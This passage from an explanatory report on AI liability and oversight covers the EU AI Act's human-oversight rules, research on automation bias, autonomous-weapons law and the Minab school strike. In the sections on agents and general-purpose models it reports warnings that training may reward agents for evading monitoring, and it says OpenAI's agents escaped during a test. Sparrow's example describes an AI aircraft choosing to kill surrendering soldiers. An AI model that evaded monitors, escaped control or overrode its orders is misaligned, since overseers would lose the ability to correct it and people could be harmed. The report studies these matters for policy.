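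However, a fund can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a country has a million household robots and 50 injuries a year that no defendant pays for, at €60,000 each. A levy of €3 per robot covers the €3 million. If one careless manufacturer with 200,000 robots causes 40 of those injuries, it pays €600,000 towards €2.4 million of harm, and its more careful competitors and their customers cover the other €1.8 million. The fund could correct this by charging manufacturers according to their record and reclaiming money from any that turn out to be liable. Both measures require tracing each injury to a manufacturer, which is impossible in some of the cases the fund exists to cover.

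At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, the federation of German consumer advocates said that the legislature should set up a fund if future incidents show the need (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). The federation's model was Germany's travel guarantee fund, which repays customers when a tour operator collapses.

A fund takes less risk by waiting to see what accidents cost than an insurer, which has to set its premium beforehand. Some bank guarantee schemes collect part of their money after a bank fails, when they know the cost. An AI fund could do the same and borrow in the meantime. It could then cover risks that nobody can yet price, including a fault that affects thousands of robots in one night. If the companies that caused the damage had failed by the time the fund collected, their surviving competitors would pay.

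## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Liability law compensates people after a machine has harmed them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies before any harm occurs. It requires companies to make sure that people can monitor, overrule and switch off AI systems in the uses it classes as high-risk. From December 2027, this duty will cover systems that screen job applicants. It addresses controllability more directly than any liability rule, but it relies on people noticing when a system has gone wrong, and experiments suggest that people often miss such failures.

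### Autonomy in the definition

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), autonomy is required, but adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning in use, is optional because of the word "may". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning.

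The Act sets a low threshold for autonomy. A program qualifies if it produces a recommendation by itself, even if it waits for someone to enter data and cannot act on the recommendation. The Act also covers more systems because it makes adaptiveness optional. Matthias based his responsibility gap on machines that keep learning, but a system that never changes after its sale can also surprise people. Uber's car misjudged Elaine Herzberg because of how engineers had designed its software, not because of anything it had learned on the road.

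Autonomy brings a system under the Act, but the strictness of the rules depends mainly on what people use it for. The Act bans some uses and lists others as high-risk, including recruitment, education, migration control and biometric identification. A spam filter and a program that ranks CVs may use the same technique, but only the CV program needs a human overseer. The degree of autonomy also matters when a company decides how much oversight a high-risk system requires.

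### What Article 14 requires

The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Under *Article 14*, which the Commission publishes with the amendments of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

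- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and "unexpected performance";
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

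Clauses (a) to (c) concern knowledge, and (d) and (e) concern power. In Matthias's account, a person needs both before anyone can justly hold her responsible. Article 14 is in effect an attempt to have such a person oversee every high-risk system. It requires providers to enable someone to notice and respond when a system does something unexpected, but not to make their systems predictable.

Clause (b) is the weakest of the five because an overseer can accept a provider's warning about automation bias without becoming any better at resisting it.

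The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But where this requirement would be disproportionate, national or EU law can lift it for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system's use and inform the provider and the regulator.

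Reed and colleagues observe that most of these are duties to take care, while the duty to suspend is absolute. They also describe how this kind of regulation creates an awkward incentive to monitor as little as possible, because a company that monitors closely will find problems and have to act on them, while one that does the minimum can plausibly claim that it did not know.

### From design to the recruiter's desk

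In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine a hiring system. Software extracts information from CVs and the job description, converts it into numbers for comparison, then scores and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. Several of these steps use a general-purpose language model from another company. Recruiters make the final decision.

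Suppose a software firm in Milan sells a system that scores and ranks job applicants to a hospital in Ghent, which is hiring a payroll manager and receives 500 applications. The firm is the provider, so before the sale it must identify the risks, test the system and write instructions. It might find that the system marks down people with career breaks and misreads scanned documents. It corrects what it can and describes the remaining problems in the instructions. It also builds a screen that explains each score, a control for changing the ranking, and a stop button that puts the system in a safe state, in which applications wait in a queue and no rejection letters go out.

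The hospital, as deployer, chooses a recruiter to oversee the system, trains her and gives her the authority to reject its ranking. She sees only a shortlist of 20 people. If the system wrongly rejected 5% of the other 480 applicants, she cannot override those 24 rejections because she never sees them. At four minutes each, reading all 480 applications would take 32 hours, and the hospital bought the system to avoid that work. Reading a random sample of 48 would take a little over three hours and would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one of the 24. Article 14 does not specify whether she must take such a sample, and the hospital rules it out if it gives her only 30 minutes for the whole task.

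The Milan firm may also lack information about components that come from its suppliers. The supplier of the language model may update it without the firm's involvement, and applicants' scores may then shift for reasons that neither the firm nor the recruiter can see. Punzi and colleagues note that the firm must still prove that the whole system complies. The Act encourages the Commission to recommend voluntary contract terms for sharing this kind of information, but the Commission had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote.

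### Can overseers do the job?

Psychologists studied automation bias long before the EU drafted the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked other information less when automation was present.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He then reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, although lawmakers were assuming they could.

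Some overseers trust the machine too much. Police in London checking a facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Other overseers distrust it when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk scores that favoured release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations did not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Green did find that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception and managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

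The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment that bears directly on Article 14. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model: a "generic" one that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, and a "fair" one that ignored both.

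In summer 2023 the researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers paid participants according to how well an applicant they chose had performed, and told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

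Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants had much of what Article 14 requires, since they knew about the bias, saw the reasons for each recommendation and could override it freely, but the discrimination still carried over into their choices.

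A rough calculation shows how weak influence can still do harm. Suppose an AI system recommends the man in 80% of the cases where a man and a woman compete, and recruiters with no preference of their own follow its advice 55% of the time. The share of these contests that men win is

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 53%

A recruiter overseeing the system could not detect a shift from 50% to 53% in her own 12 decisions, however alert she was, because a difference of that size stands out clearly from chance only after about 1,100 decisions. An employer that keeps records can discover the shift.

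The experiment was artificial, since the "job" was adding up numbers and no one's career was at stake. Medical evidence comes closer to real work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

That figure does not show that the AI made the clinicians worse. If they misread 20 scans in 100 on their own and 11 with AI, and five of those 11 errors came from trusting a wrong answer from the AI, the bias would account for about 45% of the errors even though the total had nearly halved. Those five patients would still have reason to complain, because an unaided doctor might have diagnosed them correctly.

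### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green argues that overseers who often fail can also do harm, because a rule requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should be using. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

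His remedy for a system that needs frequent correction is to improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive where errors are common, but less so where they are rare and a person has information that the system lacks. For example, the Ghent recruiter may know that a college changed its name, and no sensible hospital would abandon an otherwise good system because it lacked that information.

Green also objects that oversight shifts blame downwards. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief put the arrest down to "[s]loppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had decided that officers should use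 it. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who, like these officers, are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

The text of the AI Act avoids this outcome fairly well. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. If the Ghent recruiter misses an error because she had half an hour and no training, the hospital has broken the law and she has not. Her employer could still discipline her, and a regulator would need evidence about her working conditions to determine who was at fault.

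### Making oversight real

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from asking untrained people to check a machine quickly, alone and without feedback. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarises research that groups the conditions for good oversight into system design, the overseer's abilities and her working environment. Article 14 makes providers responsible for the design, and Article 26 covers parts of the other two by requiring deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list does not include time, although a regulator could reasonably treat it as a form of support.

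Training helps only to a limited extent. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Changing the order of work looks more promising. In some experiments, people used algorithms better when they had to make a preliminary judgement before seeing the machine's. For instance, the recruiter could score a few dozen applications herself before the system shows her its ranking.

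The professionals in the Commission's experiment said in follow-up interviews that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so training individuals will achieve little if the company rewards the wrong result. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends moving from individual overseers to an integrated system that includes training, rules for overriding and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

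Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, begins before a public agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Before the agency could use the algorithm, the public would have to be able to review the justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it. The AI Act doesn't require democratic approval, but a regulator could demand the same kind of evidence.

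There is no agreed way to produce that evidence yet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. Airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. An employer could similarly mix applications with deliberately wrong scores into a recruiter's normal work and count how many of those scores she corrects.

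It would also have to count the correct scores that she makes wrong. Suppose a system scores 10,000 applicants and gets 200 wrong. The table shows what happens if recruiters change 1% of the 9,800 correct scores.

| | Recruiters catch 25% of errors | Recruiters catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors they miss | 150 | 20 |
| New errors they add | 98 | 98 |
| Total errors after review | 248 | 118 |

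In the first case the hospital would make fewer mistakes without review, and in the second the review removes about 40% of mistakes. The recruiters have the same legal powers in both cases. A regulator who checks only for an override button cannot tell the two apart. Reed and colleagues expect the Act's detailed rules on process to lead to this kind of box-ticking.

Testing would also have legal uses outside the AI Act. *Trust and Transparency in AI* reports an argument that courts could treat a system as a defective product if its design makes effective oversight difficult. This would matter under the revised Product Liability Directive when such a system injures someone.

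### Agents that do not wait for approval

The duty of human oversight assumes that a machine makes a recommendation and a person then decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It adds that all three models assume a system that gives its output to a human.

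An AI agent can act before anyone sees its output. If the hospital's system also wrote to applicants, checked references and booked interviews, it might take 600 actions a day. Approving them at one minute each would take ten hours, so the recruiter would have to let most of them proceed without approval and rely on alarms and the stop button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to be present, only to be able to override the system, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who monitors and intervenes when necessary can protect people better than one who signs every decision without reading it. That is plausible, but such a person needs reliable signs that something is wrong. Reed and colleagues warn that training may reward agents for evading monitoring that interferes with a goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a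 government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What the Commission can enforce now

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

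In the meantime, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human behind a system has real power to intervene. Job applicants are not party to those contracts, but they can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, Article 22 could be satisfied by an employee who rubber-stamps the system's decisions, although Green notes that European data protection authorities do not accept token human involvement.

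The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind the Milan firm's product, were not postponed. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the EU market or the public. The definition does not mention loss of control. That term comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply.

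The Code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, alongside harmful manipulation, offensive hacking, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must set out in advance what level of risk they will accept, and may develop, sell or use a model only if the risk stays within that level. Article 14 requires human oversight of each high-risk system, whereas the Code deals with the model itself, before anyone has built a hiring tool or an agent on it.

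Signing is voluntary, and developers choose their own thresholds, much as the signatories of the White House accord promised to check themselves. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk binds developers whether they sign or not, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, the Commission is a forum that can impose consequences on developers, which the White House accord lacks.

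These powers may not cover a model that is still in development. Article 3 excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A model that escaped during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might therefore fall outside the rules when its developer loses control of it.

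## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes, so its duty of human oversight does not apply to weapons. International humanitarian law, the older body of rules on how armies may fight, does apply to them. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These rules rest on the assumption that a person chooses the target. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about whether weapons that find their own targets require new rules.

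### Weapons that choose after launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

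Weapons without AI can meet this definition, including landmines and some guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes drones that fly themselves to a target chosen by an operator and software that only recommends targets to an officer. Most autonomous weapons now in use attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC worries that armies are loosening these limits.

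### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the responsibility gap to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine understood the situation and did not malfunction. It had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be blamed for what the machine did.

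The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. They also could not control what an autonomous machine would choose, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the machine into battle, but her orders did not determine what it did there. Officers are held responsible for artillery shells that go astray, but Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more a weapon chooses for itself. The machine cannot be blamed either, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and nobody knows how to punish a machine.

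Sparrow considers it unjust to punish a commander for the actions of an autonomous weapon she could not control, even if the army decrees that she is responsible. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since this is the least that soldiers owe their enemies. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument applies only to a middle range of machines. If a weapon is simple enough for its user to know what it will attack, the user is responsible, and a machine that could suffer and understand punishment might itself be held responsible. Sparrow compares the machines in between to child soldiers, whom nobody can fully control or fairly blame. A weapon that matches sensor readings against a profile is much closer to the simple end of the range than the aircraft in his example.

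### What commanders and states can answer for

Lawyers often reply to Sparrow with the doctrine of command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that forces under her control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent. So although the doctrine seems to fit a commander who learns that a machine has killed surrendering soldiers and sends it out again, courts would have to extend it by analogy, as they would with an employer's liability for AI agents.

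A simpler approach is to treat the launch as the commander's own act. The ICRC argues that an attack begins when a human activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander must judge whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. If she cannot judge this and launches anyway, she is at fault for knowingly taking a risk. Courts convict a man who fires into a crowd even though he doesn't choose his victim, so the commander can be at fault even if, as Sparrow could object, she never chose to kill those particular soldiers.

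This reply works only where recklessness is enough for guilt. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under a rule that dates from the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the laws of war. A victim's government does not have to identify the officer or programmer at fault. But it must show a violation, and a reasonable mistake by an army that took every feasible precaution may not be one. Enforcement is also weak. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of Iranian victims $61.8 million, without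 admitting liability.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, proved a version of Sparrow's conclusion within a mathematical model of humans and AI agents that influence one another. They set four conditions for a fair division of responsibility, including that nobody bears more than they could have predicted and that the shares add up to the whole. Once the agents are autonomous enough, no division among the participants can meet all four. State responsibility avoids this problem, because a state can bear the remaining share without having predicted anything. That would compensate victims but would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for each death.

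### Unpredictability as the ground for a ban

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For all others, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also recommended that someone supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

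The ICRC proposes forbidding unpredictable autonomous weapons, whereas in liability law unpredictability affects who pays after an accident. It bases its proposal on an existing rule against weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. It argues that users cannot direct a weapon if they cannot tell what it will attack, and compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It is particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after launch and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody designed.

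Such a ban would also narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap. If the law forbids launching an unpredictable weapon, a commander who launches one breaks the law by doing so, and nobody has to show that she foresaw whom it would kill.

Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so much depends on the word "sufficiently". Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy radar trucks. Tests show that it recognises 95% of them and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for them. In a desert with five radar trucks and 20 lorries, it would attack 4.75 radar trucks and 0.2 lorries on average. Around a town with five radar trucks and 1,000 lorries, it would attack ten lorries on average, about two thirds of all the vehicles it attacked.

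The weapon is equally predictable in both places. Around the town, she can predict that most of its victims will be civilians, and existing law forbids the attack. The proposed ban matters when she does not know the 1% figure, perhaps because the enemy has begun to disguise its trucks as lorries or because the weapon has changed its own target profile. Hand's formula has the same problem when the probability is unknown, but the ICRC answers that the army must not use the weapon.

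The proposed ban on targeting people has a different basis. A warship remains a military target while the enemy has it, but a soldier becomes protected the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Recognising this takes judgement, because no fixed target profile captures the behaviour involved. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to leaving decisions about life and death to sensors and software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel neither fear nor anger. If he is right, a complete ban would lead to some deaths that robots could have prevented.

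### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and, for many systems, senior officials' approval for development and later for deployment. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible word and said the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation.

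Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually want the user to understand the weapon, know the circumstances of each attack, and be able to act in time. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that people must exercise this control while using the weapon, so careful design and testing cannot replace it. Armies might therefore have to keep some systems slow enough for people to control.

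Suppose a commander wants to release the weapon that hunts radar trucks over 40 square kilometres for six hours.

| | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Decides that the launch is lawful, relying on the weapon's tests and approval | Also needs current knowledge of who and what is in the area |
| Area and duration | Sets limits that suit her purpose | Keeps both small enough for that knowledge to stay accurate |
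| After launch | May leave the weapon to finish | Watches and can call it off |
| If a refugee convoy enters the area | Answers for whether she should have expected it | Must also stop the attack |

There are reasonable arguments for the American standard. A gun defending a ship against missiles has to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot, and a guided weapon may spare more civilians than one a soldier aims by hand. Most versions of meaningful control would also allow the ship's gun, since it fires at missiles and a human supervises it. The standards differ more over weapons that search a wide area for hours. The word "appropriate" lets an army decide that one judgment at launch is enough, and outsiders have little basis for judging that decision. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it at least requires someone to know what is happening at the time of the strike.

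### A treaty that most governments want

The UN General Assembly has supported action on autonomous weapons by large majorities. Its first resolution on them passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and another passed by 166 to 3 a year later. The United States voted for the first resolution, but in November 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in voting against a further one, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 156 votes to 5. In October 2026, 163 states in the same committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

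Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, however. The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the convention's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on what a set of rules might contain but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which is fighting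 a war that relies heavily on drones, supported a protocol or was at least open to one (LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026)).

The talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats told reporters that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. The members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said that governments had missed an opportunity.

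The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and the United States adds that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Both countries also make weapons, and a treaty would limit their options. Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave each army to judge its own weapons.

China has taken a separate position. Its 2018 paper described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This description combines the three properties that people fear in AI: autonomy, unpredictability and loss of control. But because no army wants a weapon it cannot switch off, a ban limited to weapons with all five features would forbid almost nothing.

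Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 landmine ban after talks under the same convention produced only restrictions. Such a treaty would probably bind few of the leading producers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

### The school in Minab

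On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. People approve each target, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon and the treaty that the ICRC wants would not cover it. The Minab strike raises the question of how much human control achieves when a person formally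 makes the decision.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database still listed the site as a military facility.

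Much of what the public knows about the approval process comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises their account. Intelligence staff, image specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that it was a military target stayed high throughout. Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team looked at the site.

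Five reviews protect civilians better than one only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date and each reviewer catches 80% of such errors. If the reviewers check independently, all five miss a given error once in 3,125 times, and the army will almost certainly strike none of the 20. If all five rely on the same database entry, the later reviewers miss whatever the first missed, and the army should expect to strike four.

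The commanders may also have known more than this account suggests. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had been reckless and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

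### Who says what about the strike

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process information while humans decide what to strike and when. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Asked in July whether he would release the investigation, he told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. But Bloomberg reports that some military personnel had expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence. So each side could assume that the other was checking. Palantir has since developed features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

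Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that he also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If so, the model's developer could not explain what, if anything, its system had contributed to a decision about whom to kill.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials blame the people who compile target lists years ahead. The compound would have been on such a list long before Maven processed it, and an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, and it suggests AI could have prevented the strike if someone had used it to question the list. But it doesn't rule out the army's use of AI as a contributing cause, since a faster system gives reviewers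 more targets and less time for each.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI ranked the school as a target, what the final approver saw, or how much the reviewers relied on Maven. It is also unclear whether the army carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Accounts of that intelligence differ. The UN mission says the United States believed a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while press reports describe an old database entry for a naval base.

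The Minab strike would probably pass a test of only whether humans exercised judgment, because several did, but it fails a test of meaningful control if the people who approved it lacked accurate information about the site. Neither result depends on an unpredictable machine. The evidence so far does not point to a responsibility gap either, since identifiable people reportedly set aside warnings they could have followed. However, no independent body has the power to hold them to account. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official said the separate investigation had replaced it.

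### Trump and Xi on human control

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

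Even in writing, Bessent's promise would require only that humans be involved, as they were at every stage of the Minab strike. It would not specify what those humans must know, how much time they must have or whether they must be able to call off an attack. Neither government has offered a way to check that the other is keeping the promise. Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is also hard to verify, but it covers a single decision that few people make and that a leader has strong reasons to keep under human control. A promise about all military decisions would cover thousands of targets a day, and armies want AI to help choose them in large part for its speed.

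## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

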